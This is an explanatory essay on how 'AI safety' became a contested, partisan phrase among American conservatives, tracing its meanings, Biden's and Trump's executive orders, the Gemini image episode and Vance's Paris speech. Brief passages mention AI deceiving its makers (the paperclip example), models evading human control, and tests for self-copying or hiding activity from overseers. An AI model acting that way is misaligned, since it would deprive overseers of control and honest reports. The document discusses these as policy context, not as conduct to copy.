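# The phrase "AI safety" in American conservative politics

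## What "AI safety" means and why its meaning matters

"AI safety" refers to work and rules meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers used the phrase first, and it entered American party politics in about 2023. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 79% of Republican voters favoured keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI then developed more slowly. Yet many conservative politicians and investors treat the phrase as code for censorship, alarmism, or regulation that suits the largest companies. President Donald Trump has called the dangers themselves a "hoax", although more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they take the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

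These people may mean different things by "AI safety." The phrase has picked up at least four meanings, and the older ones stayed in use as newer ones arrived.

### How the meaning widened

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, a news analysis from June 2024, gives the usual history. It starts about ten years earlier with researchers who worried about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Their stock example was a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which learns to deceive its makers and eventually destroys civilisation to make more. The reasoning is older than the phrase "AI safety". In the 2000s, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, researchers began to model AI systems as agents that choose whatever action maximises expected value, and to work out what could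 go wrong if such an agent acted in the real world.

For years, only a small circle worked on AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophe. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, recalled that people who studied biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. The catastrophic sense is still common among specialists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found it even in definitions that initially seem to cover harm in general, though they argue against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic risks and other risks.

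Not everyone accepts that starting point. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide to the industry's factions, "AI safety" once referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, begin with safety engineering, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, in which a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. By that standard, existential risk is itself a later addition. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to expand to cover both new kinds of harm and milder ones, and they argue that "safety" has expanded in both ways. Which meaning came first is therefore open to dispute, and this matters because people on both sides of the later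 quarrel claimed the original meaning as theirs.

According to Axios, bias and discrimination came next. AI was by then used in policing, lending and hiring, where people misjudged by skin colour or sex could lose a loan, a job or their freedom. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Nelson told Albergotti that academics and company trust-and-safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British government had tried to narrow it when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Her account of the British position is not quite right, since the institute's own description of "safety-relevant properties", quoted by Fearnley and Habli, included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. By early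 2024, the American AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, "AI safety" also came to mean filtering a chatbot's output. Developers had trained these systems on nearly the whole internet, including its lies and slurs, and retraining them to stick to the facts would have taken many months and a lot of money. So the companies added guardrails, which were patches that steer or block particular outputs. To many on the right, this looked like the content moderation they already resented on social media, and Google's Gemini image generator seemed to confirm it when it produced pictures of Black founding fathers. Axios reported that Elon Musk pushed a rival definition, in which a safe AI has no such filters, because in his view the real danger is teaching a machine to say false things to be polite.

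Companies did much to define "AI safety" at this stage, and conservatives were not the only people who objected. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three chatbot makers. They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users and governments, while leaving it unclear who would be accountable for a failure. The researchers are concerned with equity and justice, but a conservative who distrusts Silicon Valley could agree with most of what they found.

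The newest sense is protection against misuse and threats to the nation, such as cyberattacks and weapons, though writers often call this "security" instead. De and colleagues cite a common distinction in which security guards against deliberate threats, such as those from an adversary, and safety guards against situations likely to cause harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly assigns unintentional harm to safety. In practice, people often blur the two. Testing whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen concerns deliberate misuse, but it has usually been called safety testing. Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in 2025.

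Some people in the field expected trouble before any of that renaming. Albergotti reported their concerns in March 2024, days after a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI had discussed what the term should include. One attendee worried that the wider definition grouped content moderation, which is inherently political, with the apolitical work of preventing bioweapons. The risk was that "AI safety" would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI", systems they see as built to favour left-wing views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction for more than a decade, wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making bank loans fair. He also suspected that researchers on bias were deliberately widening the term to stifle work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, advised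 people simply to name what worried them. He guessed that use of the word "safety" was near its peak and that other adjectives would follow.

Albergotti agreed with the critics and drew a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates physical dangers at work. If that agency also had to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions, Albergotti argued, it would do none of its jobs properly. Worse, its uncontroversial duties would get caught in the fights over the others. Three months later, Axios described the partisan split as a fact and compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everybody supports but each side defines for itself.

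Aguirre's guess has held up well. The larger prediction is harder to judge. "AI safety" did become a partisan term, but this doesn't show that widening its meaning made it one, because some of the hostility has nothing to do with bias or speech. Gage's *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, lists what each group hears in the word "safety". Pro-industry conservatives, according to the guide, hear regulatory capture in disguise, meaning rules that the biggest firms have shaped for their own benefit. Stricter usage in 2024 would not have addressed that objection.

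### Three measures under one name

People in the field use "AI safety" to describe several kinds of work. Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that will answer the public's questions and help banks screen loan applicants. In a bioweapons test, biologists try to get the model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. In a bias audit, auditors submit pairs of loan applications that are identical except for a name that hints at the applicant's race, then compare the decisions. Engineers also install a filter that stops the model from producing hate speech.

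A person can favour or oppose each measure separately, so there are eight possible positions. A pollster who asks only "do you support AI safety?" gets a yes or a no. A voter who wants the pathogen test but loathes the speech filter could honestly give either answer, depending on which measure came to mind, so a legislator would learn very little from the poll.

The evidence doesn't suggest that conservatives would support the bioweapons test but oppose bias audits. In Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 82% of Republicans wanted the government to have the power to audit AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives and to require fixes, compared with 78% of Democrats. The question listed bias alongside regulatory violations and security vulnerabilities, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of hackers.

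### The conservative camps

Conservatives also want different things from AI. The tech right, made up of investors, founders and their political allies, wants AI built fast with few rules, and wants one federal law to override state laws. In the November 2026 edition of the guide, Gage describes the group as believing that AI means abundance and that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the tech right's best-known funder.

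The populist right distrusts large technology companies and wants limits on AI to protect workers, children and families. In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) calls them the Skeptics and includes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah. Their proposals include restricting minors' access to chatbots and limiting the construction of data centres. They also worry a good deal about jobs, but Nicastro finds their proposals on that subject vague, because the obvious remedies are awkward for a Republican.

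Conservatives concerned mainly with national security want to keep the United States ahead of China and to stop AI from helping America's enemies with weapons or cyberattacks. They are hard to place between the other two groups because their argument can support either side. UnHerd described Silicon Valley's accelerationists as using competition with China to fend off regulation. But fear of a hostile state is also a good reason to test a powerful model before anyone can steal or misuse it.

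Most Republican members of Congress don't belong firmly to any of these groups. INODS UNVEIL's *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」*, a Japanese summary of the three camps in Nicastro's essay, describes a large moderate bloc that favours growth and dislikes regulation but will accept small concessions, such as making data centres pay for their own electricity. The skeptics and the technologists are both minorities competing for its support.

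The tech right and social conservatives were allies until recently. In September 2025, WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* described a "gaping chasm" between them, and The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* has since declared the alliance over. The divide extends to the word "safety". In Gage's glossary, Trump's populist supporters take it to mean the safety of children, which they support, while the tech right takes it to be a trick by big companies. This is one observer's account, not survey data, but it would explain how a single speech about "AI safety" could please some people in a Republican audience and annoy others.

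### Frames, cues and three separate questions

In research on political language, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. A bill on chatbots, for example, can be presented as child protection or as software regulation. Equivalency framing changes only the words used to describe something, as when a surgeon gives the odds of an operation as 90% survival or 10% mortality. The equivalent for AI would be to call the same examination of a model a "safety test" or a "security test".

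Emphasis framing stresses different considerations about the same issue, such as jobs instead of extinction. One example comes from a debate on the right in Dallas in September 2026 between Joe Allen, a critic of AI, and the investor Joe Lonsdale. Allen called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and warned that these immigrants had "already broken out and invaded other companies", as Smith (2026) reported in *AI loses a Dallas debate*. Safety researchers had feared from the beginning that software would escape its makers' control, and Allen described a similar fear in terms of immigration.

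An elite cue is a signal from a party leader about which position supporters should take. Trump's use of the word "hoax" is one, because a Republican who has never thought about AI can learn the president's position from it without learning anything about AI.

Outside an experiment, a change in wording tends to come with other changes. When an administration replaces "safety" with "security", it may also adopt new priorities, and the new word may carry the president's approval. If opinion then shifts, nobody can tell whether the word, the priorities or the approval caused it. An experimenter can isolate the word's effect by changing nothing else.

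A hostile remark about "AI safety" may also express any of three attitudes: dislike of the phrase, dislike of the people who use it, or opposition to the measures. A mother who rolls her eyes at "AI safety" but wants an age limit on chatbots dislikes the phrase, and a different word might win her over. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, objected to the people. He told Albergotti that the muddle of meanings served those "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), but granted that the risk to human civilisation was a separate matter. A new messenger might do more than a new word to persuade someone with that view. An investor who believes that licences for AI models would lock out small firms opposes a measure, and will keep opposing it whatever it is called and whoever proposes it.

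Gallup's 79% mostly indicates support for measures, and only loosely, because the pollsters didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The question included the words "AI safety", so the result also suggests that the phrase doesn't repel most Republicans, at least when it appears alongside "data security". The result doesn't show how they feel about the people who campaign for AI safety, because the question didn't mention them.

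## The "woke AI" dispute and the Biden order

Two complaints about AI safety were circulating in 2023, before Biden issued his order on AI. One was that companies were training chatbots to hold left-wing views. The other was that people who warned of extinction were scaring governments into regulating a useful technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made both complaints, while Elon Musk made only the first.

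In April 2023 Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, because OpenAI was training ChatGPT "to be politically correct". Musk presented TruthGPT as a safety measure. Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023) quotes his suggestion that a truth-seeking AI might be "the best path to safety", and Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reports his reasoning that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. This isn't a very good argument, since biologists who want to understand mice also dissect them, but it shows that Musk took the danger of extinction seriously. He also told Carlson that AI was more dangerous than cars or rockets and called himself a "big fan" of regulating it.

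Andreessen went further in an essay that his firm, a16z, published that June. He dismissed four of the five supposed risks of AI that he discussed. On extinction, he argued that software has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He called the movement that worries about extinction a cult, and wrote that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". He then turned to people who want to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation, whom he called the "thought police". He knew that these were different groups, and wrote that the original AI safety people were frustrated to see the newer concern take over their movement. He also mentioned their proposal to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

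In October 2023 Andreessen published a second, angrier essay, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and this time he treated the groups as one. 404 Media quoted his list of names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology, which included "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". He also called slowing AI a form of murder, arguing that AI would have saved lives. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that his firm had a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which has a large trust-and-safety workforce.

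### What the order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two weeks later, on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Much of this very long order instructs federal agencies to write reports and guidance. Two parts matter for the later dispute.

In the first part, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report to the government if they were building a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Until officials settled on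 a better test, the rules applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

A company under these rules had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how it protected them from theft, and report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to "influence real or virtual events". The reporting rules didn't require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

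The second part concerned equity and civil rights. Biden said that AI policy must be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and cited an earlier order of his on racial equity. The attorney general was to coordinate enforcement of existing civil-rights law where AI was involved, and to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Labor Department was to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department was to do the same for software that screens tenants. Biden also encouraged financial regulators to have lenders check their models for bias. These provisions concerned decisions about people's jobs, homes, benefits and liberty, and set no rules for what chatbots should say about politics.

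The two parts overlapped in one place, the definition of red-teaming, which listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws a red team might look for. Since companies would eventually have to report red-team results under NIST's guidance, a suspicious reader could imagine officials using a weapons-testing rule to supervise what chatbots said. The order didn't require that, but its wording didn't rule it out.

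Vice President Kamala Harris made the combination a selling point. Two days after the signing, at a London event about catastrophic risk, she asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan is not "existential for him". Fortune (2024) quoted Alondra Nelson, the former White House adviser who favoured a broad meaning of safety, as saying that Harris had "opened the aperture of the conversation". Harris's approach was a reasonable way to interest people in a subject that seemed remote, but it also gave anyone who disliked the administration's views on equity a reason to dislike its AI safety policy.

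### The Gemini images

Marc Andreessen complained about the thought police in June 2023 but gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far, as Gordon (2023) noted in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. Google provided an example of this eight months later.

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to draw people. Users soon found that it drew Black founding fathers and a female pope, and produced gay couples when asked for straight ones, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* described a request for 1930s German soldiers that returned no white soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people about three weeks after the launch.

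Image generators learn from existing pictures and reproduce the stereotypes in them, so a request for a doctor may return only white men. Google tried to counteract this through the prompt, Platformer explained, so that requests for people would produce a more varied group. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong".

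Musk called the pictures "racist and anti-civilizational", and the New York Post called Google "woke". The critics had a better case than Google's apology suggests. Google decided that its product should correct for stereotypes, and it did this carelessly enough to make the pictures false, though it did not set out to falsify history. Raghavan also described the diversity tuning alongside the tuning against violent and sexually explicit images, and if Google treats the two as one job, it has little basis for objecting when its critics do too.

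Connecting the images to the government is harder. In March 2024 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded documents from Google's parent company about Gemini's training, citing reports that the Biden White House "may have influenced" it (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). The following year he sent similar demands to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. These demands aren't evidence of what the documents contain. The timing also makes it less likely that the order influenced the images. NIST had 270 days to write its red-teaming guidance, so it wasn't due until late July 2024, nearly six months after Gemini began generating images of people.

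The images became the standard example of "woke AI" anyway. In December 2024 Andreessen said AI had been "a censorship machine from Day One" and that this was how you got a "black George Washington at Google". MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, publicised the remark and his claim that censors hide behind names like "trust and safety".

### From the platform to the "woke AI" order

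In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. It said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The "leftwing" charge could refer to actual policies. By then, according to Defense One (2024), the order had led to guidance on how agencies should use AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

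In R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that Biden's 110-page order, issued without Congress, "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation. This is plausible, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, which makes such an order a natural thing to campaign against.

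Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which listed it as item (ggg) in a long series of revocations, according to the legal note in Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It also gave them 180 days to write an AI action plan. The order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of Biden's order.

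By this time, agencies had largely finished the studies Biden's order asked for. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, identified one major piece still in force on the day of the repeal, the requirement that companies share details of their most powerful models with the government. One of the first rules to go in the campaign against left-wing ideas therefore had little to do with them. The practical loss may have been modest at first because, as TIME pointed out, most leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety-testing information voluntarily. But companies can drop a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty.

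Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), was devoted to the complaint about content. It cites Gemini's images of popes, Vikings and founding fathers, though it doesn't name Google. It also cites a chatbot that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI", language similar to that of the people Andreessen called a cult.

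The order's requirements are milder than its preamble. They apply to large language models that federal agencies buy, and Trump accepted in the order that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market. The models must be truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can satisfy the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives its model. Officials may make exceptions for national security systems. If a company breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem, it pays the cost of removing the model.

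In a letter, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to fight the order, which he called unconstitutional because it used federal purchasing to push political views on them. He also argued that Republicans mistake factual answers for bias, and cited Musk's chatbot Grok, which had told a user that its makers "tried to train me to appeal to the right". Chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable, so the quotation proves little. The constitutional objection is more serious. If it would be wrong for Biden's officials to pressure companies about what chatbots say, it is hard to see why Trump's should be free to do so through contracts.

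### The argument about control of speech

The strongest version of the conservative argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. People will increasingly get their information through AI systems, which Andreessen expected to become "the control layer for everything in the world". Whoever decides what those systems may say will have more influence over public knowledge than any newspaper editor ever had. Andreessen thinks the people deciding now come from a very narrow slice of the population, the American coastal elites. They start by blocking things that nearly everyone wants blocked, and he accepts limits on child pornography and incitement to violence. But once a system for blocking content exists, officials and activists will ask for it to cover more, as he believes they did with social media. And if its operators call it "safety", anyone who objects sounds reckless.

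Researchers have found considerable support for one step in this argument, the claim that chatbots lean left. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, and most of the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. He found no such lean in five base models, which have learned from a large amount of text but have not had the training that turns them into assistants. However, their answers were so incoherent that he considered this result inconclusive. If it holds, it would suggest that the slant enters during the later training, which is also when companies teach a model what to refuse.

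Questionnaires are a doubtful way to measure a model's politics. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models gave different answers when they could reply freely instead of choosing from a list, and that rewording a question could also change the answer. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) instead collected 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and asked more than 10,000 Americans which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans saw more of it. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

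Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies. A perceived lean may also arise unintentionally, from the training text or from the people who rate a model's answers. Still, Democrats notice the slant too, so it isn't just a conservative grievance. The studies support a complaint about how companies train chatbots, but they don't show that the government caused the slant or that the people who test models for dangerous abilities contributed to it.

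### Weapons tests and the limits of the reply

Biologists can test whether a model's answers would help a novice fix a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus, and the result doesn't depend on what they think of Gemini's images of the founding fathers. The same is true of tests for whether a model can copy itself to another computer or hide what it is doing from its overseers. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on Biden's order, made a similar point to TIME in 2024, saying that if the Trump campaign thought the order's national security safeguards were "radical liberal ideas", that should worry every American.

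Andreessen accepted part of this. The one risk he took seriously in his June 2023 essay was that AI "will make it easier for bad people to do bad things", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). The bad people he had in mind included terrorists and hostile governments. He did not accept that a machine might escape human control, because he thought machines don't want anything, an argument that has no bearing on free speech. He also complained that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis, though a test of whether a model evades oversight is at least an attempt to provide one.

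The weakness in the reply is what happens after the test. If a model is good at explaining how to make a pathogen, companies usually train it to refuse, using much the same methods that make it refuse to tell an offensive joke. A conservative could therefore trust the test but not the training that follows. Biden's order partly addressed this concern by telling the Energy Department to build tests and guardrails for nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats, and to evaluate models "solely" to guard against those threats. Applying a similar limit to the whole red-teaming programme would have made the charge of censorship harder to sustain.

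### What the hostility was aimed at

Most of the public anger was about content and equity. Jordan's letters, the outcry over Gemini, the 2025 order and the platform's line about left-wing ideas all concern what AI systems say or whom they favour. If these had been the only objections, separating the weapons tests from the rest, as some researchers wanted, might have kept the tests out of the dispute.

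The investors around Trump also objected to the catastrophic-risk part of the order. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, attacked efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", alluding to the 10²⁶ threshold (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). He promised that their firm would support like-minded candidates. Andreessen criticised the same threshold and warned that America would "deliberately hamstring ourselves" while China pressed ahead. According to Fortune, the two men had discussed their proposals with Trump over dinner. In July 2024, days before Trump chose him as his running mate, Senator JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, told a Senate hearing that worries about harmful AI were being used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents".

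The administration's explanation of the January 2025 order is closer to Horowitz's argument than to Jordan's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) criticizes burdens on companies and "unnecessary government control" at length, but has only one sentence on ideological bias. The objection to regulating large models therefore probably shaped policy more than the dispute over content did, though that dispute probably did more to make "AI safety" a partisan phrase.

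Even the second objection was mostly to government rules, and only sometimes to the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. Andreessen's essays are the clearest case of contempt for that idea. Trump's repeal of the order is weaker evidence than it looks. He could have kept the reporting rules and dropped only the equity sections, but he was cancelling dozens of Biden's orders that day and had promised for more than a year to cancel this one.

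## Vance's Paris speech and the choice between innovation and guardrails

On 11 February 2025, nineteen days after Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan, Vice President JD Vance gave an early account of the administration's thinking at an international summit in Paris. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

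Britain hosted the first of these summits in 2023 and called it the "AI Safety Summit", so Vance was rejecting the old agenda along with the phrase. Earlier critics had mostly attacked AI safety as censorship or alarmism. Vance repeated some of that, but his main charge was that safety distracts a country that should be trying to win, an argument people could accept without having an opinion about Gemini's images or the risk of human extinction.

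### What Vance said

In a speech of about 15 minutes, Vance said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would resist excessive regulation, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that American workers would benefit.

Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He cited two European laws as examples, the Digital Services Act, on online content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on personal data. He didn't mention the European Union's AI Act, which had taken effect six months earlier, and he gave no example of an AI safety rule that had hindered anyone.

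The Washington Times (2025) quoted Vance's remark that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said this straight after complaining that America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, and he went on to say that countries would win by building power plants and chip factories. Safety work hardly competes with that construction, since biologists can test a model's knowledge of pathogens without delaying a power station.

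Vance's passage on bias repeated familiar complaints, including one about image generators that drew a black George Washington. Just before it, he repeated his 2024 Senate argument that safety rules protect the companies already ahead. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, an essay by a supporter in From the New World, calls this lobbying the "SBF strategy", after Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency firm FTX. According to the essay, Bankman-Fried asked Congress for strict regulation, hoping it would fall on his competitors.

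Governments should ask Vance's question, but the answer won't always be the one he expected. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a clear industry incumbent, said at the same summit that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, shared Vance's wariness of the big companies. But he pointed out in *Emergency blog post* that people outside those companies also expect serious risks soon, and that company staff had little to gain from raising the alarm under Trump.

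On jobs, Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and promised workers a seat at the table in major federal decisions. Brundage, who had helped build a team to work on the subject, replied that nobody had a plan to make this happen. At a conference the following month, Vance acknowledged "pushback from people who are worried about the disruptive effects of AI", and mentioned a journalist who thought the Paris speech had exposed a tension between techno-optimists and populists. The journalist had a point, because Vance offered the tech right a policy on regulation but offered the populist right only a prediction about jobs.

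### What the headlines left out

An Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, covered Vance's attack on regulation and his promises about bias and free speech but left out several passages about danger. In those passages, Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". While criticising European content rules, he distinguished between stopping a predator from reaching a child online and stopping an adult from reading an opinion.

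Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He added that his argument didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

Brundage inferred from these passages that Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks. He also called security "the new safety", a neglected problem that both parties could agree to work on. His reading of Vance was generous, since the speech proposed no safety rules, though the administration's plan later gave it some support.

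The United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 countries, including China, had endorsed. The signatories promised to make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but they also made commitments on gender equality and sustainability, so the refusal is only weak evidence of hostility to AI safety itself.

### The argument behind the speech

Vance's speech and his allies' writing about it suggest an argument that he did not set out formally. In that argument, rules slow AI development, and if American development slows, China takes the lead. The harms that the rules address are speculative, or the government can deal with them once they appear, so it should hold off on the rules.

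R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomes the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European regulation, which it blames for Europe's weakness in technology. It warns that if rules hobble American companies, autocratic governments will fill the void. Vance did not name China, but he spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that export cheap cameras and 5G equipment. The argument also assumes that losing the lead in AI would be worse than the harms the rules might prevent, though Vance did not say so.

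### Do rules slow development?

Compliance takes staff and time, and small firms have less of both. Vance said that some firms had blocked European users to avoid the costs of GDPR. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and blamed Europe's lack of competitiveness largely on technology regulation. Even Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in Paris to cut red tape.

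The comparison with Europe can't isolate the effect of regulation, however, because Europe and America differ in many other ways, including energy, which Vance himself discussed. The laws he named govern content and personal data, so they are also a poor guide to what a safety test would cost. The Chamber wanted a "risk-based approach" that relies mainly on existing law, and a single national strategy in place of differing state laws, so Richards was not asking for an absence of rules.

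The best evidence that standards can speed up AI adoption comes from the administration's own plan. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) says that the bottleneck is often slow adoption by large organisations rather than a shortage of models. Among the causes it lists are distrust of the technology, a complicated regulatory landscape, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Regulation and a lack of standards can slow adoption at the same time. A hospital may hold back because it can't work out which laws apply to a diagnostic model, and also because it has no accepted way to tell a reliable model from a bad one.

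America's AI Action Plan makes a similar point about the armed forces. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to use the model where lives are at stake. Research that makes models more predictable is safety work by most definitions, and it would let the military use more AI.

Accidents can also slow a technology. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Janet Egan observes that a couple of major nuclear accidents undid decades of progress, and that public acceptance of AI is already fragile. But opponents of regulation also cite nuclear power, as an industry that rules made too expensive. Neither Egan nor the White House measured how much standards would speed adoption, and voluntary standards might achieve most of that gain.

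Whether a rule slows development therefore depends on what it requires. A licence that takes a year to obtain would slow a company a great deal, while an agreed method for testing medical software might help a company find customers.

### Would slower development help China?

Critics sometimes underrate the case for worrying about China. The White House argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain military and economic advantages. There is a precedent in mobile networks, where Chinese companies such as Huawei often beat Western competitors by offering equipment, financing and support in one package, according to Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS. His colleague Caleb Withers wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were beating American ones in capability and use. A country that builds its public services on Chinese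 systems might find it hard to switch later.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025) objects to the plan's claim that AI's promise is "ours to seize, or to lose", because electricity and the internet benefited people far beyond the countries that led their development, and AI could do the same. This is a good reply to the worry that Americans would miss out on new medicines if China were ahead. It is less reassuring about weapons and surveillance, and the Center for AI Safety accepts that there are reasons to fear a China that dominates AI. It still objects that a race for dominance creates its own dangers, which the United States would have to manage because moving faster would not be enough to avoid them.

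Who is ahead in AI depends on access to advanced chips as well as speed. In July 2025 the administration reversed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said in Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* that the sales threatened "American dominance in AI". The administration kept most of the export controls it had inherited. But if the contest is too close for America to spend a few weeks on testing, selling chips to its rival is hard to justify.

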